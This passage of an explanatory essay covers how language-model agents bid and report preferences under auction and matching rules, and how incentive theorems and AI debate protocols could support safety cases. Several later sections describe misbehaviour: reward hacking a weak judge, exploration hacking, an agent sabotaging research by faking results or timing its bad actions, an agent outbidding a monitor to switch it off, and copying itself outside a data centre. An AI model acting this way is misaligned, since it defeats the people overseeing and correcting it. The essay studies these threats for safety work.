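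They compared five rules. Three never leave applicants worse off for ranking schools honestly: deferred acceptance, serial dictatorship in a random order, and top trading cycles, in which applicants trade their priorities at different schools. The other two were immediate acceptance (Boston's old rule) and a version of efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance that waives priorities without asking for consent.

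The models almost always reported their preferences truthfully under random serial dictatorship and usually did so under deferred acceptance. They misreported most often under immediate acceptance. An earlier experiment with people also provided results for two of the sets of preferences.

| Rule | Is honesty guaranteed to be safe? | Honest lists from people | Honest lists from models |
|---|---|---|---|
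| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

(The human figures in the last row come from other experiments with different instructions, so that comparison is looser.)

The models reported their preferences truthfully more often than people did under all three rules. People were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, while the models showed the opposite pattern, as the theory would predict.

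The results for top trading cycles fit the theory less well. Gemini's honesty rate under this rule was mostly between 70 and 90 percent, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under top trading cycles. The procedure is complicated, and Hoshino and colleagues think the models may have misunderstood it or reasoned too hard about how to exploit it.

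The models were also significantly less honest when the instructions described job seekers than when they described pupils or parents choosing a nursery, even though the preferences and rules were the same. Most of that difference came from GPT-5.2.

### Do the models lie when it pays?

Models that misreported under immediate acceptance often got a place they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, they often did worse, even in markets where a useful lie existed. The models could therefore exploit the simple weakness in immediate acceptance more reliably than the subtler one in the efficiency-adjusted rule.

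Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets for AI agents may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than markets for people. The results under immediate acceptance support this directly. The results under the efficiency-adjusted rule give weaker support, because the models were still honest 87 percent of the time and gained little when they lied.

The conclusion depends mostly on an inference that stronger systems might find the lies these two models missed. That seems plausible, especially since Ünver's genetic algorithms learned to manipulate the London Hospital rule when they had enough time. But the experiment didn't measure how manipulation changes as models improve. GPT-5.2 also ran with its extra reasoning switched off, and the results may differ when the model works through a problem at length before answering.

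### The right winner with the wrong bid

A much smaller experiment shows why a designer can't tell from the outcome alone whether bidders are honest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a second-price auction 30 times with each of two Meta models. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90.

| Model | Bidder with the highest value won | Winning bid was exactly 90 | Range of winning bids |
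|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75–100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |

The right bidder won every time because the two highest values were far apart. A bid of 75 still beats a truthful rival who values the item at 65, but would lose to one who values it at 80. Someone who checked only the winners would have rated both models as perfect, and might have seen the difference between them only when the highest values were closer together.

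This result is good evidence that two models can behave differently under the same rule. It is weaker evidence that Llama 4 Scout is generally truthful, because all thirty of its correct answers were for a bidder with the same value.

A software error also nearly led the researchers to a different conclusion. Their software originally took the first number in a model's answer as its bid. Llama 4 Scout sometimes numbered the steps of its reasoning, so the software recorded a step number as its bid and made the model look less truthful than it was. The researchers found the error, fixed it and ran the test again.

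### Trading by conversation

In all these experiments, the agents gave short answers to precise questions. Many companies want agents that can also find a trading partner and negotiate. The incentive theorems are of little use in markets where agents do this, because a participant has no single report to make honestly.

Hoshino and colleagues compared conversation with fixed rules by letting the same models negotiate their own matches for up to 30 rounds. When the software paired agents at random each round, they reached a stable matching no more than 60 percent of the time in any setting. Deferred acceptance produced one at least 86 percent of the time in every setting. Agents did better when applicants could choose whom to talk to, and in a few settings they almost always reached a stable matching, but the results varied widely with the preferences and the model.

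Albayaydh and Zhao tested bargaining between two agents over 100 units each of two goods, A and B. A unit of A is worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and the reverse is true for B. If they divide both goods equally, each gets a value of 150. If each takes all of the good it values more, each gets 200. The equal division looks fair but wastes a quarter of the possible total.

When the agents bargained freely and reached a deal, they got about 75 percent of the maximum with Llama 3.1 and 76 percent with Llama 4 Scout, roughly what an equal division would give them. Requiring them to make offers in a fixed format ensured that they reached a deal. It also raised the figure to 84 percent for Llama 4 Scout but hardly changed it for Llama 3.1.

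*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It can search a catalogue, message several businesses, receive proposals and pay for an order. The customers and businesses are invented, so the researchers can compare what each customer gets with the best available choice.

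The strongest models came close to the best possible result, but only when the search tool worked ideally. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast response gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer.

In a market like this, a restaurant would gain more from a faster agent than from better food. A designer could try to correct that by collecting proposals for a fixed period and showing them together, much as a clearinghouse waits for everyone's list before it starts matching. The designer could easily test this idea in the simulation, but would learn less there about what happens once businesses start to design their agents around the customers' weaknesses.

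### When the model changes

A business can replace the model behind its agents without changing anything else about them. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that such an upgrade could change a market's incentive properties unnoticed, because the rules and messages would look the same as before.

Their own comparison involved two models from one company. Zhu and colleagues' results with more capable models make the warning more convincing, since they show that a model can avoid one error and make another. Claude Sonnet 5 had no trouble with the standard description of the auction, but the menu description misled it badly. Its clock bidding also depended on how the instructions described the bidders' values. On average, it left the auction within about 50 cents of its value with one wording and more than $2 away with another.

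A designer can test the current models again whenever a new one appears, which is much easier than repeating an experiment with people. Finding out that a change has happened is harder, because the organiser of an auction usually sees only the bids, and bidders have no obvious reason to disclose which model they use or how they have instructed it.

### Many bidders with the same mistake

The effect of a bidding error on a market depends on how many participants share it. Suppose three bidders value an item at $45, $40 and $10, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If all three use a model that bids 20 percent below value, they bid $36, $32 and $8. The bidder with the highest value still wins, but she pays $32 instead of $40. If she alone had used the model and the others had bid their full values, she would have lost to the bidder who values the item at $40.

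In the auctions run by Zhu and colleagues, the bidders in each auction used the same model, so the results show what happens when copies compete, but not when different models do. A real market might contain forty agents running one model and ten running another. To predict its prices, a designer would have to test mixtures and would need a rough idea of each model's share.

Agents can make the same mistake without cooperating, but they might also cooperate deliberately, particularly if one company ran several of them and could profit in the same way as the owner of several television stations. The sealed-bid and ranking experiments gave each agent its own goal and no way to contact the others, so a designer can't use their results to judge how likely deliberate cooperation is.

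### Recognising the exercise

Hoshino and colleagues did not name the matching rules or mention dominant strategies in their instructions, but the models sometimes did both in their written reasoning. The models' training material presumably included papers and textbooks that describe deferred acceptance.

That knowledge might help an agent in a real market, and Hoshino and colleagues suggest that organisers publish clear explanations of their rules so that future models learn them. But relying on this knowledge limits how far the high honesty rates apply. The residency match has couples, second-year posts and other complications that textbook examples leave out. If a model is honest because it remembers the right answer to a familiar problem, a designer can't assume that it will work out the answer to an unfamiliar one. Claude Sonnet 5's bids show how this can go wrong, since the model mistook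 the auction for a different, famous one.

A second concern is that a model might detect a test and behave better than it would at work. Zhu and colleagues tell the model in their auction instructions that it will take part in a game, which makes the test easy to spot. Their results neither show nor rule out that any model acted differently for this reason. Researchers could check by putting the same decision inside an ordinary task, such as buying office supplies for a firm, and comparing the bids. The lower honesty rate in the job-market version of the matching experiment shows that even a small change of setting can affect behavior.

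### Moves that the test doesn't allow

The incentive theorems all assume that participants can act only through the permitted reports. Most of these tests build that assumption into the software, which accepts a number or a list from an agent and discards anything else. Even many runs would therefore provide no evidence about whether the agent would try to read a rival's bid or contact another bidder if it had the chance.

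Albayaydh and Zhao propose software that checks each message between agents before delivering it. It can reject a bid that is in the wrong form or would reach another bidder too early. In their bargaining experiment, checking made the results less variable for both models, although the difference was small for Llama 4 Scout. Such a filter is useful against mistakes and violations in the messages it checks, but agents with another way to communicate could avoid it.

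To find out whether agents would do so, researchers would have to give them the access they will have in a real market, which might include email, a web browser and the ability to run code. The researchers would also need to record everything the agents do with that access, including actions that never appear in a bid.

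## Deciding how much weight an incentive theorem gets in a safety argument

Even a test that gave agents email, a browser and the ability to run code would show only what those agents did in that test. A company arguing that its system is safe usually has to cover agents it hasn't tested, including ones not yet built. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It can cover untested agents by relying on an incentive theorem, and its readers then have to decide how much of the argument the theorem can support.

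### What a proof covers that a test doesn't

A proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy holds no matter how capable the other bidders are, so it applies to future models as well as current ones.

Tests apply much less widely than theorems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model that knew the right answer to a difficult science question was instructed to persuade a weaker model to accept a wrong one. In 198 runs each, it succeeded 12 times (6.1 percent) with a simple approach and 18 times (9.1 percent) with a more strategic one. According to the paper, these rates cover two particular strategies, so they put no limit on how often an opponent that adapts could succeed.

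Test results can also overstate safety once they are out of date. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games in which one AI system oversees another. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

Even a careful count of how many participants could gain by lying can give false comfort. In the residency match the limit was about one applicant in a thousand. Suppose that in some market one participant in a thousand could gain 1 by misreporting, and that the others would lose 0.05 on average. (The gain and the loss are invented.) Someone who misreports without knowing which group she is in can expect to get

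0.001 × 1 − 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ −0.049

so she should tell the truth. Blind misreporting would start to pay only if about one participant in 21 could gain from it.

A strategist who acts for 100,000 participants, however, may be able to tell which 100 of them are the exceptions.

| Whose preferences the strategist misreports | Exceptions | Others | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100 | 99,900 | −4,895 |
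| Only the exceptions' | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| The exceptions' and, by mistake, 1 percent of the others' | 100 | 999 | +50 |

In the last row, nine out of ten of the strategist's lies are mistakes, and it still makes a profit. (The table adds up gains calculated with everyone else's report held fixed, so the true totals could differ if the lies affect one another.) Under a strategy-proof rule, there are no profitable lies to find, as long as the theorem's conditions hold. Without such a rule, a low count of profitable lies protects a market only from participants who can't find them.

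### What the conditions cost

An engineer would reply that the proof is about a model. The deployed market can fail if any of the five conditions such proofs assume does not hold. These include limits on what agents can do and the assumption that they decide separately and play well.

A designed market can also fail because of a part that its designers didn't control. Economists helped design some of California's electricity market, but other parts stayed under regulation, and Roth describes the result as an unworkable hybrid. Wholesale prices were free to rise and went far above the regulated prices that utilities could charge customers, which nearly bankrupted the utilities. A proof about bidding in the wholesale market alone wouldn't have ruled this out.

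If a safety team is 95 percent confident in each of the theorem's five conditions, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75 percent, because the five 5 percent chances of failure could add up to 25 percent. If the conditions fail independently, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

A stronger theorem might guarantee a good result in every case instead of on average. If it needs the same five conditions, the team's minimum confidence that they all hold stays at 75 percent. Better evidence that brought confidence in each condition to 99 percent would raise that minimum to 95 percent. With the current evidence, a theorem that needs only four of the conditions would raise it to 80 percent.

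A stronger theorem can still help indirectly. If participants can easily see that a strategy is safe, more of them will probably play it, and whether they play it is part of the fifth condition.

The 75 percent is also a lower bound on how likely the theorem's conclusion is to hold, because a market may work well even if a condition fails, as the residency match did when couples entered it. But confidence in the match then came from its record on real preference lists, and a new market has no such record.

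### Five steps for assessing a theorem

A safety team can use the proof and still take the engineer's objection seriously if it works through the following steps:

1. State the claim about the deployed system. "Second-price auctions are strategy-proof" is a claim about a set of rules. "No agent in this auction can gain by misstating its value, given the access it has" is a claim about a system, and it can be false when the first is true.
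2. List every condition the proof uses, including those hidden in definitions such as "bidder" and "value".
3. Grade the evidence for each condition. It may be enforced by the system, measured in the system itself, measured somewhere similar, or merely assumed. If a condition is false, the team can't use the theorem until it changes the design or finds a theorem that doesn't need the condition.
4. Estimate the harm if each condition fails, since the theorem puts no limit on it.
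5. Name what would detect a failure, and which changes would reopen the assessment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, for borrowing the term "safety case" from other industries without following their usual practice. Those industries use safety cases to manage risks throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used them to justify deploying a system they have already built.

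### An auction of computing time

Suppose a cloud company sells each hour on a cluster of processors in a second-price auction. Fifty AI agents bid, each for a different customer. The company claims that an agent can't do better than to bid what the hour is worth to its customer, and that the hour therefore goes to the customer who values it most.

| Condition | How it could fail here | Grade at the start |
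|---|---|---|
| Agents can act only by bidding | An agent finds rivals' bids in a shared log, or floods the server so that they arrive late | Measured, if testers with the agents' access have tried both |
| Each agent knows what an hour is worth | A job needs two hours in a row | False |
| The company runs the rules as written | The company invents a bid just below the highest one | Assumed, until bidders can check the bids |
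| Nothing outside the auction changes the payoffs | Agents have fixed budgets and meet again an hour later | False |
| Agents decide separately and bid truthfully | Twenty agents run the same model, or two customers make a deal | Measured elsewhere, with other models and instructions |

The second condition fails for any job that is worthless when half done, because the agent may win the first hour and be outbid for the second. This is the exposure problem from the spectrum auctions. The company could solve it by selling longer blocks, or by changing the software so an interrupted job can resume later at no extra cost.

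Budgets cause a less obvious failure. Suppose agent A values each hour at 70 but has 100 to spend on two hours, and agent B values each hour at 60. If both bid truthfully, A wins the first hour for 60 and has 40 left, so B wins the second for 40 and gains 20. But if B bids 69 for the first hour, A pays 69 and has 31 left, so B wins the second for 31 and gains 29. B profits from a false bid, although each auction on its own is strategy-proof. The company could avoid this by billing customers at the end of the month instead of enforcing daily budgets.

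After these changes, none of the theorem's conditions is known to be false. The company can use the theorem to support one part of its claim, that no agent gains by misstating its value in a single auction when it acts alone. That part holds for future models too. The company still needs evidence that agents can't access each other's bids, and it still needs to test whether the models its customers use bid truthfully with the instructions they have.

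Most failures here would do little harm. If the hour goes to a customer who values it at 60 instead of one who values it at 70, the loss is 10, and the company can run a better auction an hour later. The harm could be much greater if one of the jobs is the software that monitors the other agents, because an agent that outbids the monitor switches it off for an hour. The company should reserve time for that job outside the auction, however good the evidence for the theorem is.

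To detect a failure, the company could watch for prices that fall while the queue of jobs grows, and for second-highest bids that are regularly just below the highest. It could also sell an occasional hour at a random fixed price. If an agent accepts a price of 65 but never bids more than 40 for similar hours, it is probably understating its value. The company should reopen the assessment when a customer changes the model behind its agent, agents get new tools, or one customer starts to control several agents.

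### Debate between AI systems

Some researchers hope to use an incentive theorem to train AI systems to be honest on questions that people can't check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the winner receives the reward in training. In market design terms, debate is a mechanism in which the statements are the reports, the verdict is the outcome, and the designers want honesty to be the best strategy.

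The 2018 paper supports the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time who works alone can settle questions in the class NP, where somebody can supply a proof of the answer that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. A judge who watches a debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

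Irving and colleagues acknowledged that whether debate works in practice depends partly on empirical questions about people. Their experiment used an image classifier as the judge rather than a person. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when it saw six pixels of a handwritten digit.

The "optimal play" condition turned out to be very demanding. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. Real debaters can't, and a dishonest debater can exploit that.

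Suppose two debaters are arguing about whether a huge number is prime, and the number is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test tells both debaters that it has factors, but nobody knows a quick way to find them. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If he picks the wrong range, he loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in early experiments as well as in theory.

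The 2023 paper removed the need for exponential effort, but its protocols require a debater to write out a complete argument in enough detail for a human to check. For a complex piece of software, that would mean documenting every part of the code.

### Giving the opponent an easier job

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to keep debates between two AI systems short by changing what the opponent has to do.

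1. Alice answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true. He doesn't have to find the false one.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She then breaks that claim down in the same way.
4. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim. Alice earns a reward if Bob was wrong in the direction she named.

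Alice also earns smaller rewards along the way when she correctly predicts how Bob's estimates will contradict each other. In the prime number example, Bob can say that each range has about a one in ten chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't reliably pick a range where he is badly wrong, and her trick earns her very little.

Under the main theorem, an honest Alice can secure a certain minimum reward against any Bob. For every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward down using limited extra computation.

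The first part requires that Alice can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up and that her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

For example, Alice might argue that most published studies find a drug effective, because two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. A one-in-four chance of error in each favourable study could be enough to overturn the conclusion for certain, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one error is enough, and ρ is 50. The protocol rejects a true answer when Alice has no stable argument for it, which makes debate less useful but doesn't reward lying.

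The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. This is weaker than strategy-proofness in one important way: Bob has no single strategy he can safely follow against everyone, because his good strategy can depend on Alice's.

It also shows only that a good Bob exists. The proof constructs him with a procedure that requires the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run it. Training would have to find him some other way. Their limit on Bob's size includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of claims in each step. That factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

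### A stronger theorem about the same judge

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed the first weakness. In its protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks one of her claims, and the debate continues with that claim.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies favour the drug, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable are not, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If the argument has three levels like this, his chance is at least 1 in 64 per debate. Over 200 debates, he has about a 96 percent chance of catching her at least once. If each level has 99 studies, checking every claim would mean checking almost a million.

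Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. This matters because a strategist could pick out the exceptions to an average guarantee, as in the example with 100,000 participants.

But both theorems model human judgement as an oracle that answers any question and whose answers count as correct. A stronger result about this oracle is no evidence that people resemble it. The new theorem may help with a different part of the argument, because Li and colleagues expect training to find dominant strategies more reliably than Stackelberg equilibria. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems while treating human judgement as a black box, so theorists will have to assume something about how people judge to make further progress.

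### From the theorem to a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate. The example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company and might sabotage that work, for instance by faking results. The argument has four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, the agent won't get much worse in use, and the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

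| What the company has to show | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Good debaters exist that don't need unrealistic amounts of computation | A proof |
| Training has settled down | Further training brings little extra reward |
| It has settled on the best way to play | Weak theoretical evidence, and no reliable method yet for the main danger |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | A proof |
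| Examining every possible argument would lead to the truth | Theoretical arguments and trials with human judges |
| Small errors wouldn't change the answers | Left blank |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training, with checks that it is set up correctly |
| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation |

Proofs support two of the eight rows. The sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind, and the prover-estimator theorem is a candidate for both rows.

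In the third row, the main danger is exploration hacking. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments won't learn to use them. The theorem describes the best way to play, but such a model would have settled on something else. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap.

The calculation in the last row has to allow for an agent that chooses when to act badly. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1 percent of its actions are bad, and it needs 30 bad actions to sabotage a research paper. If bad actions occur at random, a run will contain about ten, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But over 100 runs, a rate of 1 percent allows 1,000 bad actions, and the agent could take them all in one run. In the sketch, frequent retraining and resetting the agent's computers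 after every run are meant to prevent this. The sketch lists coordination between runs as a possible flaw in the argument.

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues concluded that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". Experiments since then have tested two of the weaker rows.

### Training debaters and testing judges

The best evidence on training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, using a weaker AI model as the judge. In ordinary training, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. In debate training, a critic argued against each solution, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6 percent with ordinary training, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3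 percent when trained on the correct answers, so debate closed a little under half of the gap.

Debate didn't work at first, though. The judge tended to favour length, so the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, and the researchers had to add a word limit. They couldn't have learned this from the theorems, which assume the judge is an oracle with no preference for long answers. The results are encouraging for a simple form of debate about maths problems, but they don't test the prover-estimator protocol.

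The evidence on human judges is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people answered questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong AI model raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which still left more than four answers in ten wrong. A conversation with one AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer didn't help.

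AI judges gave less consistent results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall was not statistically significant. This inconsistency matters for the safety case because the sketch uses an AI simulation of a human judge during training.

Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

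Participants in both studies had to judge a whole debate. In the protocols with theorems, a human judges only one narrow claim at the end, which should be easier, so the theorems' assumption about judges may still hold there. But the results do show that a company would have to test that assumption, with debaters who are trying to mislead.

### Provable security in cryptography

Cryptographers have had a similar dispute about their own theorems. A security proof usually shows that anyone who could break a scheme, in the ways a formal definition allows, could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring very large numbers. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes objected that the name overstates what these proofs establish, because the definitions and assumptions may not fit real use and the proofs may contain mistakes.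 The theorist Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, which defends rigorous work on the foundations of the field.

Both sides can cite the history of OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994, and cryptographers accepted it as provably secure against a strong kind of attack. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the argument. Other cryptographers soon proved that the method was secure when combined with RSA, the encryption system it was mostly used with. So a published proof had been wrong for years, but people could find and repair the mistake because the argument was written down precisely.

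Debate theory has already had a case like this. An early version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and fixed the error. A safety team should therefore add "the proof is correct" to its list of conditions, especially when the proof is new.

Correct security proofs can also fail to cover an attack. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out secret keys by measuring how long a computer's calculations took. Standard definitions of security didn't account for an attacker who could measure time. Similarly, a correct incentive theorem can fail to cover an agent that reads its rivals' bids in a log.

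The assumption behind debate has less support than the one behind RSA. Mathematicians have tried for decades to find a fast way to factor large numbers, and their failure is good evidence for RSA's assumption. The assumption that human judges don't make systematic errors hasn't survived any comparable testing, and the experiments so far count against it.

### Failures that people can see and undo

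Market designers often got a condition wrong and still ended up with a market that worked. The FCC, for example, changed its rules several times after bidders exploited them. Designers can learn this way only if somebody notices the failure and the damage is small enough to repair.

The first requirement is hard to meet when the aim is honesty on questions that people can't check. If a false answer convinces the judge, the developer records a success. Kenton and colleagues needed the known answers to maths problems to see that their model was getting worse. On questions without known answers, the same rising rewards would have looked like progress. A developer can mix in questions with known answers, but this helps only if the model can't tell which they are.

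Buhl and colleagues build the second requirement into their argument by limiting it to "low-stakes" uses. A use is low-stakes if the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small compared with everything at stake. If a decision can do at most 1 unit of harm and the company retrains the agent after every 100 decisions, the agent can do at most 100 units of harm before the company has a chance to correct a problem. If one decision can do a million units of harm, retraining more often doesn't help much.

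The sketch's imagined company therefore keeps the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for about 12 hours and sends out a research paper, then the company resets the machines, erasing everything else. Before anyone uses the paper, a separately trained version of the model debates it several times, and the company discards the paper if it fails any debate. For uses where a few errors could be disastrous, the sketch's third and fourth claims no longer hold, and the company would need strong evidence before deployment that the agent won't behave differently in use.

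Even in the data centre, resetting the machines can't undo everything. A paper that is subtly misleading without being false might pass every debate and influence the company's research for years. If the agent copies itself to an outside computer first, the reset comes too late. Buhl and colleagues list such an escape as a separate threat, but work out their argument in detail only for sabotaged papers.
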